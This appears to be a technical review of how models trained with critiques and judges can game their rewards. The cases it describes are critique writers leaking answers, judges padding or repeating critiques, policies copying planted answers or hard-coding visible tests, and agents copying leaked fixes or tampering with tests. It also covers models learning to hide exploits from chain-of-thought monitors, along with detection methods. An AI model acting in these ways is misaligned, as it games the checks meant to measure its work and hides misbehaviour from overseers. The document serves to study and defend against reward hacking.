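A critique model rewarded for successful refinements can increase its reward by including the solution in its critiques. In the cos 2θ problem, suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time after a critique stating that the sine must be squared, and 98% of the time after one stating that the answer is 7/25. The critique that gives the answer earns almost twice the expected reward.

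Whether a critique model is gaming its reward when it supplies a correct solution depends on the model's purpose. If it will also be available after deployment, a correct solution may be what the user wants, but supplying one defeats the purpose if critiques are available only in training. The incentive to supply solutions is strongest when the critique model can see the reference answer. Without it, the critique model would have to solve the problem itself, so the reward might turn it into a second solver.

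In HiLL, for example, the policy's reliance on hints rose steadily when the hint writer's reward didn't penalise it.

TAIScore has no comparable penalty. A critique that points out a weak paragraph and supplies a finished replacement could score well on all four ratings, because it addresses a real weakness, the policy can follow it easily, the paragraph improves and the text stays on topic. DPO would then train the policy on prose the critique model wrote. This might still improve the policy, but it would be closer to imitation than to learning from criticism.

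In a task with two possible answers, even a critique that only marks an answer right or wrong reveals the correct one. If the policy labels a caption sarcastic and the critique marks that label wrong, the only remaining answer is "not sarcastic". A corrected label in ProCrit therefore doesn't show whether the policy understood the feedback.

### Gaming a reward for agreement with people

One way to avoid rewarding refinements is to compare critiques with those that people wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) trains a judge that reads two answers, writes a critique of them and chooses the better one. Such judges usually train on whether their choice matches a human preference, but with only two options, a judge can choose correctly for bad reasons.

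Wang and colleagues found that models often make the correct choice but write a flawed critique. This happened in 26% of correct choices for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human critique closely enough, so sound objections that the human annotator left out would also count as flaws.

RM-NLHF adds a reward for the judge when its critique agrees with the human one. Agreement was first measured by recall, the share of the human critique's points that the judge also makes. The judge learned to write too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

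They replaced recall with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match. A judge gets the agreement reward only if F1 exceeds 0.5 and its choice is correct. In longer training runs, the judge found another way to raise the reward, by repeating the same critique. Its responses became very long and the agreement reward rose, while the reward for correct choices fell.

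The table shows how both strategies could work when the human critique makes two points. It assumes that the model comparing the critiques initially counts each repetition as another match.

| Judge's critiques | Recall | Precision | F1 | Agreement reward under the F1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matching point and one other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Both matching points among 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | No |
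| One matching point nine times and one other | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | Yes |
| The same critiques with repetitions removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

Switching to F1 removed the direct incentive to write as many critiques as possible, but it didn't prevent the second form of gaming. Wang and colleagues responded to the repetition by instructing the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. They don't report how often critiques repeated themselves before and after this change. In a separate analysis, the finished judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained only on correct choices. This makes a general collapse into stock phrases unlikely, but a single critique could still repeat itself.

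Many training examples have no human critique, so RM-NLHF trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the agreement reward for them. If MetaRM stays fixed, it becomes less accurate as the judge's critiques change. Updating it throughout training kept its accuracy high on a validation set. These updates make it harder for the judge to produce critiques that MetaRM can't assess, but MetaRM learns from the comparing model's scores, so it would reproduce any flaws in them.

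Another safeguard is to withhold the agreement reward when the model chooses wrongly. Without this rule, agreement with human critiques stopped improving or fell late in training. The rule raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 0.6 points. The published averages give 2.0 points, but the full method's seven scores average 63.4%, not 64.8% as published. Correcting this error also reduces the benefit of the agreement reward itself from 3.2 points to 1.9.

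### What human critiques are worth

Human critiques are expensive, so trainers need to know how many they need and whether the benefit extends to examples without one. A small test by Wang and colleagues suggests that language models can recognise a good critique much more easily when they have a human one for comparison. The researchers labelled 49 machine-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then asked language models to do the same. GPT-5 mini got 24 right on its own and 42 when it could compare the main points of each critique with a human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45.

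Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, an October 2026 paper by several of the researchers behind MulFeRL, tried to get more from a limited number of human critiques. They trained judges on 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 had a human critique and the rest only a preference label. A rubric generator learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

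$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

If a critique matches two of four points, omits one and gets one wrong, its score q is 4/7, or 0.57. Covering the omitted point would raise q to 6/8, or 0.75. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the critique score.

When every critique in a group leads to the wrong choice, EnGRICH uses a method similar to Critique-GRPO. The judge revises one randomly chosen critique using the rubric and its labels, and if the new choice is right, the revision replaces the original for training. The prompt doesn't reveal the correct choice or that the first choice was wrong, so that the judge can't simply switch to the other option. But with only two options, a judge that switches for a poor reason still gets the right choice, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

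The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Supervised training on human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| GRPO, rewarding format and correct choices | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH gains about three points over GRPO on both models. In this rerun by a competing team, RM-NLHF gains 0.3 points on one model and loses 0.2 on the other, so its original advantage almost disappears.

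In ablations on Gemma3-12B, the human critiques helped little by themselves. When EnGRICH scored critiques and guided revisions only for the 12,000 examples with a human critique, the judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with GRPO. When the rubric generator was frozen after its initial training on human critiques, the judge averaged 66.7%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on extending the human criteria to the other 48,000 pairs and adapting them during training.

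Including the critique score in the reward also improved the critiques. With the full method, 17.1% of the judge's correct choices had unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without the score. Li and colleagues then tested the method with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 pairs. Accuracy and critique quality improved with each increase.

Outside knowledge also came from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than either judge. It turned the human critiques into reference rubrics and labelled the verifier's training examples. Having it write the rubrics without the human critiques would show how much those critiques matter.

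Better judges also produced a better policy. Li and colleagues used each judge as the reward source for 100 steps of GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the policy scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the judge trained only on correct choices, and 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH judge. EnGRICH also led by about two points on each of two chat benchmarks. The RM-NLHF judge did about as well as the one trained only on correct choices. Wang and colleagues had found a clear advantage for their RM-NLHF judge in a similar test, with 52% wins against 39%.

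EnGRICH's scoring rule closes one of the loopholes in RM-NLHF but leaves the other partly open. A judge gains nothing by repeating a critique, because each point in the rubric can match only once. But comments unrelated to the rubric don't reduce the score, so a judge could still write many comments to try to cover more points. This doesn't seem to have happened, since EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods. However, that result comes from a single pass through the training data, and the repetition in RM-NLHF appeared only in longer runs. Li and colleagues warn that their safeguards don't eliminate reward hacking.

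## Can the trained model exploit critiques instead of learning the task?

When a critique reveals a solution, the policy can earn reward by copying it. The policy could also learn to exploit the judge that scores it, or to write programs that pass only the tests it has seen. Researchers have observed most of these behaviours in reinforcement learning without critiques. There is much less evidence from critique-based GRPO, so some of the risks are still inferred only from incentives.

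### Copying the answer

Song and colleagues published one case from training with critiques, the refinement that changed 56,861 to 56,841 without any new working. We can't tell from one example how common copying is, but a small calculation shows how it could do harm.

Take the eight failed attempts at the cos 2θ problem in which five leave the sine unsquared, two use 2 cos θ and one subtracts wrongly. The critique reveals that the answer is 7/25, and the policy writes this refinement:

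> The double-angle identity gives cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin θ = 1 − 6/5. Simplifying, cos 2θ = 7/25.

The last step is false, since 1 − 6/5 is −1/5, but the verifier checks only the final answer and gives a reward of 1. Suppose the refinement replaces one of the two attempts that used 2 cos θ. Under Dr. GRPO, it gets an advantage of +0.875, and each of the seven failures gets −0.125. The unsquared sine appears in the refinement and in five failures, and the advantages of these six responses add up to 0.875 − 5 × 0.125 = +0.25. Leaving aside importance weights and policy shaping, the update makes the mistake more likely. Even if all seven failures had shared the mistake, the total would only have fallen to zero. Without the refinement, this group would have left the policy unchanged.

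The update also teaches the policy to write 7/25 after a calculation that doesn't produce it. That could help if the same problem comes up again, but not on other problems, so copying should raise training accuracy more than test accuracy.

GOLF's prompt forbids working backwards from the answer, but its reward for maths can't enforce this rule. A judge could check whether the reasoning supports the answer, but the policy might learn to fool the judge. Keeping the answer out of the prompt is simpler.

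### Reflection without the answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, tested leakage by training a policy with the correct answer to each problem in its prompt. Training accuracy rose sharply, but test accuracy was no better than with GRPO. The test result is more informative, because the policy could read the answers during training. The abstract on the ICML website, *Bootstrapping Language and Numerical Feedback for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, calls naive reuse of text from training "often counterproductive", but this experiment shows only that leaked answers didn't help.

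For some rollouts, LANPO (language-and-numerical policy optimisation) adds one of the policy's earlier attempts at the same problem to the prompt, without the reference answer or any indication of whether the attempt was right. The policy critiques the attempt step by step and writes a new solution, which the verifier scores. In the cos 2θ example, the policy would have to notice the missing square by itself. Withholding the answer and verdict limits copying but doesn't rule it out, because the policy can still earn reward by repeating an earlier attempt that happened to be right.

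LANPO can also use solutions to other problems, which can't reveal the answer to the current one. When Li and colleagues put these solutions directly in the prompt, the policy often ignored them. They therefore had the policy summarise its solutions as general lessons, and used only lessons from closely related problems.

The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, with nothing added to the prompt at test time.

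| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8 | 62.3 |
| LANPO, earlier attempts at the same problem | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| LANPO, lessons from related problems | 44.7 | 64.9 |
| LANPO, both | 44.1 | 62.9 |

The gains are small, and combining the two kinds of feedback did worse than using either alone. The paper's text gives the combined version's score on the smaller model as 47.38%, but in the results table that score belongs to the version trained on lessons from related problems, with lessons also in the prompt at test time. The 44.3% is also the best of three settings. With earlier attempts in 25%, 50% and 75% of rollouts, the gains over GRPO were 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 points. Li and colleagues show the run with leaked answers only as a curve, so it's hard to say how much of LANPO's gain comes from hiding the answer.

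Restricting the lessons to closely related problems raised accuracy from 46.4% to 47.4% when the policy also had lessons at test time, but lowered it from 45.6% to 44.7% when the policy had none.

Leaked answers improved GOLF's maths results and did no harm in Critique-GRPO. Both methods add refinements only to groups where every attempt was wrong, so most of the reward for answering the plain problem still comes from unaided attempts. This may limit the damage from copying.

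### Answers planted in prompts

The clearest evidence of copying comes from experiments without critiques. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer before each maths problem, disguised as a problem number. For example, the prompt for a problem about how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form begins with "24.", which is the answer. In one response, the model reached a wrong intermediate result and then switched to 24 at the end. Its reasoning looked normal and never mentioned the number in the prompt.

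The researchers tested for copying by replacing the planted answer with a wrong one. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on prompts containing the planted answer had learned to copy the number, and it failed when they changed or removed it. They mainly used RLOO, a method closely related to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. GRPO runs showed the same trend.

They also tested indirect hints by replacing a number such as 12 with "3x3+3". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps when the hint stated the answer directly. It took longer when the hint required one to three steps of calculation, but the reward approached the maximum in every case. A filter that removes "7/25" from critiques would therefore not be enough, since "one minus 18/25" gives the same answer. A larger model that read the reasoning could catch the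 copying more often with indirect hints, because the model being trained had to write out the calculation.

In these experiments, unlike in most critique-based methods, the planted answer stays in the prompt during the update, so the policy learns to look for an answer and use it. When a method trains on a refinement as an answer to the plain problem, the prompt contains no answer to find, and the policy is more likely to memorise the answer. GOLF trains in both ways. Its separate training on refinements keeps the maths critiques, which include the correct answer, in the prompt, so that part of its training closely resembles the planted-answer experiments.

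### Detecting a copied answer

A model that copies an answer doesn't need its written reasoning to get there. Wang, Joshi and colleagues use this fact in a detection method called TRACE. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and measure the average reward at each point. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
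|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| The model copies the answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

TRACE uses the area under this curve, which the average approximates. It flags a response whose score is higher than the model's average score before training. In one maths test, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning. In the corresponding coding test, TRACE scored 0.6 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored below 0.1.

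TRACE would be less reliable on refinements, because a model with the answer in its prompt can give it early even if its reasoning is sound. Swapping the answer in the critique for a wrong one would be a more direct test. If the new refinement ends in that wrong answer, the policy is probably copying.

Gradients can reveal copying earlier. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, which computes how the model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. It computes this change for small sets of added weights in five layers, compresses the result into a short vector, and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A person or a strong model then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the copying.

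On maths problems with planted answers, GRIFT worked from the earliest checkpoints tested, before copying became dominant at around step 20. At that stage, TRACE scored at most 0.53, and a model that read the reasoning scored at most 0.43. GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were copied, because its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. It scored about 0.8 on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can pick the right answer for bad reasons.

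Using GRIFT to select responses for fine-tuning reduced copying and improved performance on the real task. A trainer could screen refinements the same way before adding them to a group, though this use is untested. Putting a detector's score into the reward is riskier. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a policy penalised for high TRACE scores would learn to copy in ways that TRACE misses.

### Pleasing the judge

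When no program can check an answer, the policy can earn reward either by writing a better answer or by exploiting the judge's preferences. On open-ended chat, GOLF uses the same Qwen3 model to assign rewards and write critiques, so the critiques may show the policy exactly what the judge rewards.

Suppose the judge scores answers higher when they end with a summary, although people find these summaries tedious, and the policy adds one to 2% of its answers. About 85% of groups of eight would then contain no summary, so with the reward alone the policy would be slow to learn to add one. A critique that asks for a summary could put one in almost every refinement. The policy would then learn to exploit the judge faster, for the same reason that critiques speed up learning.

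Using a different model as the evaluator helps with only part of this problem. GOLF uses GPT-4o, and the table shows how GPT-4o's scores might change depending on what the policy learns.

| What the policy learns | Qwen3's reward | GPT-4o's score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write better answers | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| To use a phrase that only Qwen3 likes | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
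| To add padding that both models like | Rises | Rises | Falls |

GOLF's scores from GPT-4o rose during training, so the policy can't have learned only quirks of the Qwen3 judge. But the evaluation isn't fully independent of the training, because GPT-4o wrote the reference answers that the policy has to beat. The judge sees these answers when it writes critiques, so the critiques may steer the policy towards a style that GPT-4o favours. Huang and colleagues also report the best performance from each run, and may have used GPT-4o's scores to choose it. The competing methods share many of these advantages, so the problem affects the absolute scores more than GOLF's lead.

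A stronger evaluator can also be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges that reason before giving a score. With enough training, even Llama-3.1-8B found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The policy in this experiment didn't learn from critiques, but one of the two models that Huang and colleagues trained with GOLF was the same size and from the same family.

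The closest evidence about refinements comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), in which models repeatedly revised essays in response to feedback from a language-model evaluator. The evaluator's scores rose while human ratings fell, even though the models' weights never changed. GOLF refines only once per group, but it also trains on the results, which could make the effect last. The most direct safeguard is to have people rate a sample of answers at several points in training and check whether their ratings rise with the judge's.

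A trainer can also try to detect exploitation inside the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO against a learned reward model. In a test of whether models keep correct answers when a user disagrees, the rate of sycophancy rose from 34% to 68%. Their defence is an auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The policy's reward becomes

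$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where γ sets the severity. With γ = 1, a response with a reward of 0.9 and an A of 0.1 would earn only 0.09. The auditor learns by competing with a second policy that searches for responses with high rewards and tries to escape detection. With the auditor in place, sycophancy was 36%, and helpfulness stayed almost as high as without it. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, so it could work with an open model such as Qwen3 but not with GPT-4o behind an API.

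Judges can also fail by being too lenient. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on office tasks, using a language model for part of the grading. The grader didn't penalise invalid tool calls enough, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. They added stricter programmatic checks, shortened the rollouts and gave malformed calls a reward of zero. Training was stable for the next 100 steps.

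### Weak first drafts

A method that rewards improvement between two attempts could encourage the policy to do badly on the first. This concern rests on reasoning about incentives, and no one has yet documented such a failure in critique-based GRPO.

Suppose one policy gets 60% of its first answers right and fixes half of the others after a critique, so 80% are right in the end. Another policy always starts with an easily corrected mistake and also gets 80% right in the end. The table gives the average reward for the whole exchange under three rules.

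| Reward for the exchange | 60% of first answers right | All first answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward minus first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sum of both rewards | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum, ending the exchange once an answer is right | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the reward for improvement between the first and second answers applies to both, it favours a policy that starts badly. Summing the two answers' rewards instead favours good first answers, but ending the exchange early removes that preference.

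The two-answer GRPO runs by Song and colleagues are an indirect test because they ended exchanges early. First answers in these runs were about as good as those in one-answer training, or much better, so there is no clear sign that the policy learned to write weak drafts.

GOLF avoids the incentive by calculating advantages separately for original answers and refinements, so a wrong first answer gains nothing when a later refinement succeeds. If the refinement joins the original group, the wrong answers left in that group get a negative advantage.

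RLTF-SD subtracts the average first-answer reward from the reward of each refinement, so a correct refinement gets a larger advantage when more first answers fail. This does not encourage weak first answers, because the advantage applies only to the refinement's tokens. Since RLTF-SD trains on the refinement as an answer to the plain problem, a correct refinement makes correct first answers more likely. However, the full method also includes two-answer GRPO, and the indifference in the last row of the table could still apply to that part of the training. Tracking unaided accuracy throughout training would show whether first answers were getting worse.

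### Fitting the visible tests

For programming tasks, the critique often consists of error messages and failed tests, which show the policy some of the inputs that its program has to handle. Take the earlier task of averaging a list and returning 0 for an empty one. If the visible tests use only the lists [2, 4] and [], this program passes both:

```
def average(xs):
    if xs == [2, 4]:
        return 3
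    return 0
```

The usual remedy is to split the tests into public ones, whose results can appear in critiques, and private ones, which stay out of every prompt. For a private test with the list [1, 2, 6], the correct output is 3, but the program above returns 0. If only the public tests determine the reward, the private tests can reveal this kind of fitting but not prevent it. If the private tests also count towards the reward, a program that returns fixed outputs for the public tests no longer earns full marks. The trainer then needs another set of tests for evaluation, because the policy has trained on the results of the private ones.

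Beigi and colleagues observed models fitting their programs to visible tests in reinforcement learning without critiques. The models could write general solutions, hard-code the expected outputs or tamper with the tests. The researchers used GPT-4 to identify programs that gamed the tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Programs that gamed the tests (%) | Pass rate on held-out tests (%) |
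|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| PPO with the auditor | 18.4 | 38.4 |

PPO raised the held-out pass rate by 5.5 points even though more than half of the programs gamed the visible tests, so a trainer who looked only at the held-out score would have missed the gaming. The gap between the public and private pass rates is a better warning sign.

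Private tests also have limits of their own, as the next table shows for four kinds of program.

| Program | Public tests | Private tests | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method that the policy has learned | Passes | Passes | Often passes |
| Fixed outputs for the public tests | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Memorised solution to a training problem | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Solution copied from leaked files | Passes | Passes | Passes only if those files leak too |

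The third row fits Adhinarta and colleagues' finding that SDPO did much better on private tests for the training problems but no better on new problems. This shows that private tests can't replace new problems, though it doesn't prove that the models memorised solutions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues saw their coding agents copy code from leaked files. Some agents retrieved the official fix from a repository's history, and others found the target code in build folders, software packages or caches. In one early run on feature-development tasks, agents copied code this way in 12.3% of all attempts and 42.8% of rewarded attempts. Private tests would not have detected the copying, because the copied code was correct. The researchers removed the leaked files and protected the tests against tampering. Critique-based training would need the same precautions, especially if the critique writer can search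 the files and quote from them.

### Pressure on written reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer affects the policy's written reasoning indirectly. A step-by-step critique targets particular lines of that reasoning, and training on the refined response changes them. This is useful when the critique corrects the mathematics, but the policy could also learn to leave out lines that reveal bad behaviour.

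Suppose a refinement contains the sentence "The critique gives 7/25, so I'll end with that." If a critique objects that this isn't a derivation, the policy could derive the answer properly, or it could delete the sentence and present 7/25 as if it followed from the previous line. The verifier would reward both, but deleting the sentence would make the copying harder to see. A trainer might also want to discard refinements that mention a critique, since the deployed model won't have one. This could also favour concealed copying, because the filter would catch only open copying.

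Concealment matters because developers use written reasoning, or chains of thought, to look for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious actions for developers to block or review. The reasoning may show an intention that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, but if training also targets the reasoning, the intention may become hidden there too. Wang, Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which strong pressure from a monitor taught a model to hide its exploits.

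AI companies have already put some pressure on models' reasoning by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI training runs in which the language models that assigned rewards graded chains of thought. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure would damage monitorability, and it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos.

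OpenAI's policy concerns graders, so extending it to critique writers is an inference. A critique might exert stronger pressure than a grade, because it identifies the line to change, whereas a grade applies to the whole response. But a critique of a maths solution is mostly about the maths and rarely needs to mention the model's intentions. Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems less of a concern so far, since training at current scales did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*.

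If a model writes its reasoning separately from its solution, the trainer can show the critique writer only the solution. The critique may then miss where an error began, but the policy is less likely to learn to rewrite its reasoning to satisfy a reader. With SDPO, the trainer could also re-score only the solution's tokens. Neither precaution works if the solution is the model's only written reasoning, because a step-by-step critique then has nothing else to assess.
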